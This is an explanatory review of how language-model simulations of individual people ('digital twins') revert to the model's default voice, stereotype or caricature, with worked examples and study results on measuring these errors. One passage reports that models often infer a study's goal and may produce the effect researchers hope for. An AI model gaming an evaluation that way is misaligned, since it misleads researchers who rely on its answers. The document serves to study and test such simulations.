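# Caricature and reversion to the model's default voice in simulated individuals

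## What is being simulated, and three ways it can go wrong

A simulated individual is a language model prompted or trained to answer as one particular person. (A language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues.) Social scientists use them in place of survey respondents, software developers use them as stand-in users, and companies sell them for market research. Researchers call a simulation a digital twin when it draws on data about a real person, whose own answers can be used to check it.

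A simulated individual can sound like the real person and still misrepresent what that person thinks. The simulated opinion may come from the model's usual way of answering, from a stereotype of the person's group, or from an exaggeration of the person's known traits. Understanding how a model simulates a person helps to tell these errors apart.

### How a model comes to play a person

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the continuation of an enormous body of text by a great many authors. Good prediction requires some grasp of who is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a speech by Barack Obama: a model that continues it well must have something like a model of Obama. A pretrained model therefore has no single voice. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem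 Models for Human Simulation*, describe it as a mixture over authors. They write the probability that a human speaker produces an utterance u in a context c as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z covers whatever the text leaves unstated about the speaker, such as mood, beliefs and aims. In effect the formula picks a speaker who fits the context and then writes what that speaker would write. A vague context fits many speakers, so the possible continuations vary widely. Pretraining pushes the model towards this distribution.

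Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer. This produces one recurring character, usually called the Assistant. The character had little detail at first. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, ChatGPT's first standing instructions opened with little more than a statement that "Assistant" was a large language model from OpenAI, and the companies later added more.

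Researchers disagree about how much of the earlier variety survives post-training. Marks and colleagues think post-training refines one character among the many that the model can still simulate. Kang and colleagues think it makes the personality part of z depend very little on c, and that the model loses much of its ability to take on whichever speaker the context calls for. Most simulations run on post-trained models and rely on that ability.

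The persona is the description, records or training that specifies whom the model should play. The simplest kind is a sentence or a page in the prompt. A fuller kind puts the person's records in the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) supplied each person's answers to more than 500 questions this way, roughly 128,000 characters per person. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training; *Point of Order* (2025) uses it to produce speakers for simulated civic deliberation. *Personality Latents* (2026) uses a method between prompting and fine-tuning. It leaves the model unchanged and condenses up to 32 of a person's posts into 24 vectors, which are placed before the prompt and act like a system prompt.

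The model already has habits when it receives the persona by any of these routes. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, states that a persona "does not land on a neutral model".

### The default answer and the unfamiliar question

Those habits show in the default answer, which is the answer the same model gives to the same question when it is told nothing about the person. The default is specific to one model in one setting. In *CoMPosT*, an early study of caricature in simulations, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) warn against treating it as neutral, since models with no persona lean towards particular perspectives, including Western and masculine ones.

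Developers deliberately shape a model's default voice on political questions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company trains its model, Claude, to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and repeats the instruction in its chat site's system prompt. A model trained this way will probably lay out the considerations on each side when asked about a contested regulation.

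A similar policy at OpenAI may help explain why a simulation's voice changes more easily than its views. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Under this policy, hints in the context may shift tone and style, but only an explicit instruction should override objectivity. OpenAI wrote this for assistants, so applying it to simulated people is an inference. But if a model behaves as intended, a few pages of someone's prose would be enough to change its voice, though perhaps not its views.

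An unfamiliar question is one whose answer doesn't appear in the person's recorded material, even in other words. The model can answer a familiar question by copying from that material, so a correct answer shows little more than that it found the right passage. When a question is unfamiliar, the model has to draw on something else, and it can always fall back on its own default.

Such gaps are common. There is plenty of material on celebrities and fictional characters, but *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) points out that information about private individuals is often sparse, and that the question determines which facts matter. A short list of traits fits a vast number of people. Kang and colleagues add that two runs from the same list may therefore produce people who contradict each other, which they blame on the experimenter's incomplete description, not on the model. A model given only an age,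 a gender and an occupation still produces a distinct personality, which *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) attributes to learned associations between descriptions and traits. The finished answer doesn't show where the added details came from.

### One question, four answers

One invented example is an essayist who has written for twenty years against regulations such as hairdressers' licences, zoning limits and taxi permits. Her signature image is the fence that people in a trade put up to keep others out. Readers remember the fences but are less likely to remember her reasons, which nearly always concern buyers who cannot see what they are paying for and newcomers who cannot compete for those buyers' business. She once praised, in passing, a law that makes lenders state their interest rates in a standard form. She has never written about hospitals.

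A proposed rule would require hospitals to publish their prices before treatment, and she would support it. A faithful simulation might answer: "I have complained about fences for twenty years, and this one is a gate. A patient who can't see the price can't walk down the road to a cheaper hospital. Make them post it, then leave them alone." In this answer, she takes a side for her own reasons and remains suspicious of further rules.

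Reversion is when a simulated individual's answers move towards the model's default answers. Here it might produce this answer: "There are fences on both sides of this field. Posted prices would help patients compare, but small hospitals would bear the cost, and a great deal depends on how the rule is drafted." Only the fence metaphor is hers, and the rest is what the model would have told anyone.

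Stereotyping means answering as a typical member of the person's group would be expected to, despite contrary evidence about the person. A stereotyped answer here would be, "Government has no business telling hospitals how to bill. Cut the red tape and competition will bring prices down." Many people in her camp might say this, and a model could write it without having read her work. It is also hard to reconcile with the column on lenders.

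Exaggeration gives a person's distinctive traits or themes more weight than the person gives them. An exaggerated simulation might answer, "Every rule is a fence. Show me a new one and I'll show you who is hiding behind it. Tear it down." The answer is unmistakably an imitation of her, but she uses the fence to ask whom a rule keeps out, while the simulation uses it to condemn every rule. Cheng and colleagues call this caricature, a portrait that overstates what sets its subject apart and so keeps the subject recognisable. A caricature can also exaggerate a stereotype, so both errors may appear in one answer.

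The stereotyped answer and the exaggerated answer both oppose the rule, so they would get the same score on a yes-or-no survey item. They differ only in their reasons. The reverted answer is harder to catch by reading, because each sentence is defensible and the wording suits the person being simulated.

### Prior and evidence

Peng and colleagues, who ran a mega-study comparing digital twins with the people they simulate, suggest a Bayesian view of this. The model's default is a prior, a starting distribution over possible answers. Facts about the person are evidence that should move that distribution, and an answer that moves too little is "shrunk" towards the default. (Their "base model" is a model with no persona; elsewhere the term usually means a model that has had only pretraining.) The general idea appeared earlier in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which compares a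 dialogue agent to an improvising performer who starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the scene goes on.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the update for a persona c against its complement c′, given a context x:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

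The left side is the log odds after reading the context. The right side is the log odds before reading it plus the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c accounts for the context than c′ does.

The same rule works for a single opinion, shown here with invented numbers. Let c be "she supports the price rule", and start from even odds. Suppose her long habit of opposing rules is half as likely in a supporter as in an opponent, a ratio of 1/2. Suppose also that her stated reasons, including the praise for the lending law, are eight times as likely in a supporter, a ratio of 8. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply.

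| Answer | Treatment of the evidence | Odds of support | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Both pieces at full weight | 1/2 × 8 = 4 | 80% |
| Reverted | Both pieces at a quarter of their weight on the log scale | 4^(1/4) ≈ 1.41 | 59% |
| Exaggerated | The anti-regulation habit counted five times | (1/2)^5 × 8 = 1/4 | 20% |
| Stereotyped | Only her camp counted, with a ratio of 1/3 | 1/3 | 25% |

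Reversion is too little movement away from the model's default voice, exaggeration is too much movement based on something true of her, and stereotyping is movement based on the wrong evidence. Without any of her essays, 25% would be a reasonable estimate based on the camp label. That estimate becomes a mistake when the essays are available and the label overrides them.

One problem with this account is that a balanced answer is a poor prior. If people were evenly split on the rule, most would support or oppose it quite firmly, but a model trained to be even-handed gives every one of them the same hedge. The default answer may therefore be a bad guess even for someone about whom nothing is known.

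It is also unclear how freely post-trained models update. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, each further record helps, but less than the one before. If Kang and colleagues are right that personality has largely stopped depending on context, further records might barely help. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, sketches a model that starts from the Assistant and moves away as evidence for another character builds up, though G. calls this reading speculative and tested only one model. Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits gain weight in every character the model plays, as one of several possible explanations for some odd behaviour outside ordinary dialogues.

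### Ignorance, refusal and fading

Some failures look like these errors but need a different response. Suppose someone asks the essayist what a hip replacement costs in the next county. She doesn't know, so a simulation that says so is faithful. According to *CHARM* (2026), the limit that matters is the character's knowledge, not the model's. *Staying In Character* (2026) tests this by making "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge" the correct choice whenever the character had no access to the fact.

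A simulation can also fail because the model lacks information about the person. If nobody supplied the column on lending, a hesitant answer about hospital prices may reflect missing evidence, and adding the column should change the answer. If the column was already in the context and the answer stayed close to the default, the model gave the column too little weight.

Refusal is easier to spot than reversion. A reverted answer stays in the role, but in a refusal the simulation stops speaking as the essayist and explains that an AI cannot speak for her. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) describes the equivalent for a game villain as "breaking character into a helpful assistant". *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) covers a case in between, where safety training makes a model's villains less convincing without causing an outright refusal. This is closer to reversion than to refusal, because the model stays in character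 but its content grows milder.

A character can also fade over a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as a progressive divergence from the assigned role, and cites the hypothesis that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) measures this kind of loss against the same model with no persona. Fading and reversion can end at the same default answer, so a hedge about hospital prices sixty turns into a conversation could be either. Asking the same question at the start of a fresh conversation helps to tell them apart. If the first reply already hedges, the length of the conversation did not cause it.

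## Choosing questions that are new to the simulated person

A test for drift needs questions that the essayist has never answered. A simulation may do well on new questions close to what is in her record but fail on more distant ones, and a single average score can hide that failure.

### Four distances from the record

| Distance | Example for the essayist | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
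| Withheld item from a known questionnaire | She filled in a survey about licences for twenty trades, and the tester hides her answer about florists | Her answers to very similar items |
| New item on a known topic | Should dog groomers need a licence? | Her general position on licensing |
| New topic | Should hospitals publish their prices? | Her reasons, if they carry over |
| Change of view under new evidence | A trial finds that hospitals raised prices after publishing them. Does she still support the rule? | Her reasons, and how much each matters to her |

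If the simulation gets even the question about florists wrong, it is probably making little use of the record. If it gets that question right but hedges on hospitals, it is more likely failing to apply her reasons to a new subject.

To make sure a question is new to the simulated person, the tester has to check what the real person said, not only what the interviewer asked. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews and tested the simulations on the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes. To stop the model from looking up answers, they compared the wording of all 54,694 possible pairs of GSS and interview questions, first with a language model and then by hand, and removed 27 GSS questions. Even so, the interviews contained the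 answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The tester should also collect the real person's answers before running the simulation. A fluent simulated answer may sway the essayist if she reads it first, and it may lead the tester to read an ambiguous reply from her as a match. The essayist should give her reasons as well as a yes or no, since a stereotyped answer and an exaggerated one can both oppose the hospital rule.

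### Leakage

A question that is missing from the person's record may still be in the model's training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "leakage" for any feature of a test that lets a model use information it shouldn't have, and "contamination" for the case where the test itself was in the training data. Famous experiments are an obvious risk because their results are published, often with an explanation of the mistake most people make. A model can therefore produce the typical answer or the textbook one without using anything about the person.

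If a model was trained on the essayist's column on lenders, leaving the column out of the prompt doesn't stop the model from drawing on it. This problem can arise with any published author, and it could also arise with research participants, because some datasets of their answers are public and later models may be trained on them.

Models often recognise what a study is for. *The PIMMUR Principles*, a 2025 paper on simulated societies, reports that six frontier models, given the instructions from 576 simulation studies, correctly inferred the goal in 65.2% of cases. Classic games from game theory were especially easy. A model that recognises a study can produce the effect the researchers were hoping for, though it won't necessarily do so.

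This weakens a common argument for simulation, that a model which reproduces known results can be used where no human data exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, count memorisation among the threats to that argument. They cite an analysis of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A model that had only learned that published experiments tend to find significant effects would show this pattern, though it could have other causes.

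General knowledge can also affect a simulation. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built digital twins of 2,058 Americans and ran them through an anchoring experiment, in which people see a high or low number before making an estimate and their estimates drift towards it. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, and the anchor had no effect, although it did affect the human participants.

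Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure real things with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Five models rated both while playing people who knew little about the subject and, according to the prompt, had never heard of the item. When two of the models were asked directly, in 96 questions each, the simulated people never claimed to know a real item. But the models' knowledge still affected the ratings, and real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented partners on a seven-point scale.

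For real items with a bad record, the average gap was only 0.08 points because two opposite effects mostly cancelled out. These items were rated 0.36 points lower than their invented partners when the question concerned a documented hazard, and 0.44 points higher when it concerned a company or organisation. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings of the same pairs, so real people might show some of these gaps too, since they may find a real name more plausible than a made-up one.

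The best protection is to write new questions and keep them and the person's answers offline until the test is over. For questions about products or policies, invented examples help. A tester can also ask the model which study each question comes from and drop any it can identify. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* makes it possible to compare new experiments with classic ones on the same people. The tester can also rerun the questions with no persona, and again with a different person's record. If the score barely changes, it doesn't depend on the person.

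### The human ceiling

Even the real person would not score 100%, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Researchers therefore ask participants the same questions again, usually about two weeks later, and use the agreement between the two sets of answers as a human ceiling. Relative accuracy is the simulation's score divided by that ceiling.

Toubia and colleagues withheld 88 questions, drawn from behavioural-economics experiments and a pricing study, and later repeated them. A yes-or-no answer scored 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A numerical answer scored 1 minus the error as a share of the possible range, so a twin that answered 4 when the person had answered 6 on a seven-point scale scored 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. On average the twins scored 71.72% and the people scored 81.72% against their own earlier answers:

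71.72 / 81.72 ≈ 0.88

The twins were thus about 88% as accurate as the people themselves. That sounds close to perfect, but random guessing scored 59.17% on the same tasks, partly because near misses earn credit. Its relative accuracy is 59.17 / 81.72, or 72%. A more informative figure is how much of the distance from guessing to the ceiling the twins covered:

(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 12.55 / 22.55 ≈ 0.56

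A simulation can also score above the ceiling. Suppose a person has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, through haste or a misreading. If she answers the question twice, her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always gives her settled view will match any one of her answers 90% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 110%. A simulation with a relative accuracy near 100% can therefore still have room for improvement.

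### What 85% leaves out

The best-known figure of this kind comes from the first version of the interview study by Park and colleagues. An AI interviewer asked each participant about their life story and their views on social issues, and followed up on their answers. The researchers then put the transcript in a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the simulations predicted participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated those answers two weeks later.

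That number alone doesn't show that the model learned much about anyone. On many survey questions most people give the same answer, so a model could score well by always giving the popular one. A 2026 revision of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes the figures needed to check this. The last two columns below are calculated from its accuracy scores.

| Source of the answers | GSS accuracy | Relative accuracy | Distance covered from most common answer to ceiling |
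|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A simulation built from demographics reaches 76% relative accuracy but does barely better than predicting the same answer for everybody. The interviews clearly help, but they close half of the remaining gap, a more modest result than readers might infer from the 87% figure.

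To detect reversion, the tester also needs the model's default answers, which are not the same thing as the most common human answers. Park and colleagues compared simulated answers with both the model's default answers and the real person's answers for 200 participants. The demographic simulation agreed with the default 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers in the prompt, agreement with the default fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. (An answer can match both, so the two figures may add up to more than 100%.) The demographic simulation's relative accuracy doesn't show that its answers were closer to the default than to the person.

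In personality tests, too, predicting a middling score for everyone produces small errors for most people and large errors for the unusual few. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which had models estimate personality scores from people's writing, found that many setups gave scores close to what the model would predict for people in general, so low average error was poor evidence that a model had captured the individual.

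Simulations that do well on one kind of question may not do well on another. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews helped simulations predict people's attitudes but not their choices in five economic games played for real money. In the games, none of the simulations did reliably better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Their mean errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the average choice and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

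### New topics and changes of mind

The GSS results mostly concern withheld survey items. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested the two greater distances. It covered three policy topics: universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning for taller apartment buildings. It kept 54 participants from a pool of more than 120 after checking the quality of their answers. In a questionnaire, participants rated their support for each policy from 1 to 10, the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5, and how hypothetical developments would change their views. A chatbot then interviewed them about their reasoning.

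The resulting 1,742 test items fall into two tasks. In 356, the model infers a present belief, such as whether the person thinks more reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras. In the other 1,386, the model predicts how the person would update their views under a new condition, such as how they would rate the policy and how much privacy would matter to them if the authorities kept camera footage for only two days. These updates count as correct if they fall within one point on the five-point scale or two points on the ten-point scale.

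| Source of the answers | Present belief | Update |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, 14 days later | 84.84% | 85.66% |
| Best model on each task | 77.57% (Qwen-plus) | 68.61% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on the same topic | 74.66% | 63.11% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.56% | 44.64% |
| GPT-4o with someone else's interview on the same topic | 54.45% | 39.30% |
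| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.49% | 39.83% |
| Most common answer, given for everyone | 65.77% | 58.18% |
| Random guessing | 51.89% | 43.12% |

The best model came within about 7 points of the human ceiling on present beliefs but fell 17 points short on updates. Qwen-plus, which led on present beliefs, scored 58.93% on updates, hardly more than the most common answer would have earned. (Its average error was much smaller, though, at 1.40 points against 2.54.)

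Many of the update errors came from predicting no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49% of the time, but it predicted the direction of the change correctly 89% of the time. This inertia differs from reversion because a simulation that still supports posted prices after the essayist has read the damaging trial is repeating her old view, not the model's.

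When GPT-4o received another person's interview on the right topic, its accuracy fell to roughly the level it reached with demographics alone, or below. The gain from the original interview therefore came from details about that particular person, not simply from having more text about zoning or cameras. But when GPT-4o received the right person's interview on the wrong topic, it predicted present beliefs no better than it did with demographics alone, and updates only about 5 points better. Both scores were below what always guessing the most common answer would have achieved.

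Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic instead of building a consistent picture of how a person reasons. On this reading, a model given an interview in which someone worries about cameras and privacy can link that worry to a question on the same topic, but doesn't infer what it implies about the person's attitude to a public health system. Results from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, fit this well. On present beliefs, it did better with a stranger's interview on the right topic (60.44%) than with the person's own interview on the wrong one (55.76%). GPT-4o showed the opposite order, so the relative importance of topic and person seems to depend on the model.

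The fall between topics may also occur because a person's views on cameras reveal little about their views on zoning, in which case even an excellent judge of character would do worse. But some people do apply the same reasons to different subjects. Li and colleagues describe a participant whose concern for safety and dislike of redistribution appeared in all three topics. For one of four people they examined separately, GPT-4o identified 92% of present beliefs whether the interview covered the same topic or a different one, compared with 31% without any interview. Four hand-picked cases can't establish how common this is, but they show that a model can sometimes infer a person's beliefs on one topic from an interview on another.

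Longer interviews made little difference to predictions of updates. As the prompt grew from five question-and-answer pairs to the full interview, accuracy on present beliefs rose by 5.2 points, though with wide uncertainty, while accuracy on updates changed by no more than 1 point. The position of the useful evidence mattered more. In a follow-up with 23 participants, replacing the later answers with unrelated text about the weather did not reduce accuracy, but removing the first seven answers reduced it substantially. For the essayist, this suggests that the column on lenders could help more than another dozen columns on taxi permits.

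The study is small, and its human ceiling is based on even fewer people, because the researchers kept only 13 of the 18 participants who took the retest. The 95% interval for updates is roughly 81% to 90%. The beliefs are self-reported, and the updates are people's guesses about how they would react to an imagined event, so their reactions to a real one may differ. The researchers tried the swap between topics only on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, and newer models may carry more from one topic to another.

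The study also has no human benchmark for prediction across topics. The retest measures how consistently people answer for themselves, not how well someone else could predict their views on zoning from an interview about cameras. A tester working with the essayist could create a benchmark by giving her columns to a few careful readers and asking them to predict her answer on hospital prices. If they do no better than the simulation, the columns may not contain enough information to predict her answer.

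## Measuring how far answers are pulled toward the model's default

The model's default answers help a tester interpret both a simulation's matches and its errors. Suppose a simulated person supports a policy, as the real person does. If the model also supports the policy when given no information about her, the match is weak evidence that the simulation has captured her view. An error about her view counts as reversion only if it is in the direction of the default.

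### Four sources of answers

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their funhouse-mirror study, compared four sources of answers to the same questions.

| Source | What the model receives | What the answers represent |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | Everything on record about the person | The simulation under test |
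| Demographics only | Age, sex, education, party and similar facts | What group labels can achieve |
| No persona | The questions and nothing about the person | The default answer |
| Random answers | Nothing, since no model takes part | What guessing can achieve |

Comparing the full persona with demographics alone shows whether the individual record improves the answers, and comparing demographics with no persona shows whether the group labels do.

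A tester can obtain the model's default answers in two ways, which may give different results. Peng and colleagues kept the instruction to answer as the person described but left the description empty, so the model played an unspecified person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* dropped the role and asked the model to answer about itself. A model might rate itself as calm and open-minded but rate an unspecified person lower on both traits. A tester who doesn't know which default a simulation is drifting towards should collect both.

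It also helps to collect each default answer several times. Models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so two runs of the same question can differ. If two default runs differ by half a point on average, a half-point difference between a simulation and the default may be only random variation.

### A worked example

Suppose five people rate a policy from 1 to 7, and the model with no persona always answers 5. The numbers are invented.

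| Person | Own answer | Twin's answer | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Accuracy is again 1 minus the average miss (the mean absolute deviation) as a share of the scale. The twins miss by 3, 1, 1, 0 and 1, an average of 1.2, and the scale runs over 6 points:

1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80

The default is off by 1.8 on average, so its accuracy is 0.70. The twins are only a little more accurate.

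Correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. The people's mean is 4 and the twins' mean is 4.8. Multiplying each person's deviation from the first mean by the twin's deviation from the second, and adding up the products, gives 7.0. The squared deviations add up to 20 for the people and 2.8 for the twins:

7.0 / √(20 × 2.8) ≈ 0.94

This is close to a perfect 1. The twins put the five people in almost the right order.

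The ratio of standard deviations compares how widely the two sets of answers spread. Here it is √(2.8/20), or 0.37, so the twins differ from one another a little over a third as much as the people do, a pattern called under-dispersion.

The twins' answers are also closer to the default than to the people's answers, with mean distances of 0.6 and 1.2. Each twin's answer lies between its person's answer and the default, or matches one of them, so these distances add up to the mean distance between the default and the people, 1.8. On average, the twins' answers are a third of the way from the default to the people's answers.

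The calibration slope comes from regressing the real answers on the simulated ones. It equals the correlation divided by the ratio of standard deviations, or here, more directly:

7.0 / 2.8 = 2.5

When two twins differ by one point, the people they simulate differ by 2.5 points on average. The twins' answers broadly show who is more favourable, but the differences between them are far too small. Twins' answers can therefore correlate highly with people's answers even when they revert strongly to the model's default.

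In this case a tester could correct much of the error by stretching the twins' answers. The regression line turns twin answers of 4, 5 and 6 into 2, 4.5 and 7, which cuts the average miss to 0.6 and raises accuracy to 0.90. The line was fitted to the same five people, so a fair test would need new ones. Stretching can't correct twin answers that put people in the wrong order.

Person D's view is the same as the default, so we can't tell from her twin's perfect answer whether the model used her record. Questions on which the person and the default differ are more useful. For the essayist, that means asking the model about hospital prices with no persona before deciding how much weight to give her simulation's answer.

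The correlation here is calculated across people on one question. Park and colleagues' interview study correlated answers across questions for one person at a time. That can give a much higher figure, because almost everybody agrees more with certain statements than with others, and a model can reproduce that pattern without any information about the individual.

### The Columbia mega-study

The mega-study applied these measures to 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. It had 1,784 participants, according to *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, Scimex's news release on the study's 2026 publication in *Science Advances*. They came from the panel that Toubia and colleagues had recruited for building digital twins. The studies covered subjects such as online privacy, luxury goods, political donations and hiring algorithms. Some repeated famous experiments, but many used unpublished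 or newly written material. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, was used to simulate each participant from their earlier answers.

The last column below converts the accuracy scores into average errors on a seven-point scale.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average error on a 1-to-7 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 1.51 points |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 1.52 points |
| No persona | 0.734 | 1.60 points |
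| Random answers | 0.629 | 2.23 points |

The default alone achieves 88% of the improvement over random guessing. Adding more than 500 answers from the person reduces the average error by less than a tenth of a point. The difference between using the full persona and using 14 demographic facts is too small to distinguish from chance.

Using the full persona improved the ordering of people more than it improved accuracy. On a measure of how far people felt they lacked control, the correlation was 0.105 for twins built from demographics and 0.555 for twins built from the full persona, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Such a large gain in correlation was unusual. Across all 164 outcomes, the correlation was positive for 157 but averaged only 0.197.

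Peng and colleagues also measured the mean distance between the full-persona twins' answers and each of the other sets of answers, as a share of the scale. It was 0.132 for the demographics-only twins, 0.175 for the default and 0.252 for the humans. The full-persona twins thus resembled a generic persona more than the people they were supposed to copy.

The distances don't add up as they do in the worked example, though the two cases look alike. The default's accuracy is 0.734, so its distance from the humans is 0.266. If every twin's answer lay between its person's answer and the default, the distances from twin to default and from twin to person would also add up to 0.266. They add up to 0.427. The excess is twice the average distance by which the twins' answers fell outside that interval, so that average is roughly 0.08 of the scale, or half a point out of seven.

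The twins moved about one point away from the default on a seven-point scale but ended up less than a tenth of a point closer to the people they simulated. Some moved in the wrong direction, and others overshot. Random variation between runs probably accounts for part of this, because the main experiment used a temperature of 0.7. Even so, reversion cannot be the only error, since a twin can move away from the default without getting closer to the person.

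### What the twins got wrong

The first of five distortions that Peng and colleagues describe is insufficient individuation, which covers the weak correlations and the narrow spread of answers. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 146 of those. In a study of attitudes to redistribution, for instance, almost every twin reported that its father's education had ended with high school.

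The twins also had ideological leanings that their human counterparts did not share. They were more inclined to think that people are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone, and more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges. They also objected less to hiring algorithms and considered targeted advertising less intrusive. Peng and colleagues describe these leanings as pro-human and pro-technology. The leanings don't fit neatly on a left-right scale, since the twins were also more likely to agree that people should take care of themselves.

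For the essayist, such a leaning could produce the right answer for the wrong reason. A model that generally favours rules about fees may support published hospital prices whether or not it uses her column on lenders.

Hyper-rationality is the tendency to know more and reason better than the person being simulated. The twins knew far more than the humans about the fees businesses charge, understood better how recommendation systems work, and more often chose the textbook response to problems about using data. They did so even though the prompt had told the model to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

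Accuracy also varied between groups of people, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. They were also more accurate for political moderates than for people who were very liberal or very conservative. They did best for people who attended religious services once or twice a month, and worst for those who went weekly or never. The researchers suggest that the training data may represent some groups better than others. Reversion to a middling default would also help explain the results for politics and religion, since it reduces accuracy very little for moderates.

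The remaining distortion is stereotyping, which showed up most clearly as exaggerated political differences in views on regulation.

The size of these problems depended on the subject. Correlations were higher for social questions, except where one answer was socially desirable, and lower for political ones. When asked to consider the other side, the twins changed their attitudes less than the humans did, although Peng and colleagues had expected that a model trained to be obedient might give up its stated attitude too readily.

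Two further experiments tested default effects, where people favour an option because it applies unless they choose otherwise. These are unrelated to the model's default answer. The humans were more likely to accept a green energy plan when it was the preset option, but presetting made no reliable difference to their willingness to donate organs. The twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy. Organ donation is the classic example of a default effect, made famous by a 2003 paper, so the twins may have been reproducing that published finding instead of these participants' behaviour.

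A study of misinformation supports the same conclusion. Prompts to think about accuracy had no reliable effect on which headlines the humans were willing to share, but they improved the twins' choices, as earlier research would predict. But knowledge of the literature can't explain every result. In the attraction effect, documented since 1982, adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The humans showed this effect and the twins did not.

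Experts found the twins hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the effects of five experiments. The 95% confidence intervals around the average forecasts contained the humans' result in all five, but the twins' result in only two.

### Does low variation show reversion?

If a model has little information about people and its task is to make the best guess about each person, its answers should vary little. The narrow spread of the twins' answers therefore doesn't prove that the answers are being pulled toward the model's default.

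Let h be a person's answer, and let m be the average answer among all people who share everything the model knows about this one. Guessing m gives the smallest possible squared error on average. The part that the model can't predict, h − m, is uncorrelated with m, so the covariance of h and m equals the variance of m. Their correlation r is therefore

r = Var(m) / [SD(m) × SD(h)] = SD(m) / SD(h)

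For an optimal guesser, the ratio of the guesses' standard deviation to that of the real answers therefore equals the correlation between the two. If the correlation is 0.2, the guesses should vary only a fifth as much as people's answers do.

The model could instead draw an answer at random from those that similar people give. These draws vary as much as real answers do, so the simulated population looks realistic. But a draw and the real answer share only m, so their covariance is still Var(m), which equals r² Var(h), and their correlation falls from r to r².

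Here are the results for r = 0.5, with the variance of the human answers set to 1.

| Method | Ratio of standard deviations | Correlation | Calibration slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess for each person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Random draw from similar people's answers | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Population average for everyone | 0 | undefined | undefined | 1.00 |

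The model has the same knowledge in the first two rows but uses it differently. Someone who wants to know what the essayist thinks needs the best guess, but simulating a crowd requires the random draws, even though they predict any given individual less well than the population average does. The twins' answers about their fathers show the conflict. High school may be a sensible guess for many individual fathers, but it is absurd for a whole country to have hardly any fathers who stopped earlier or went further.

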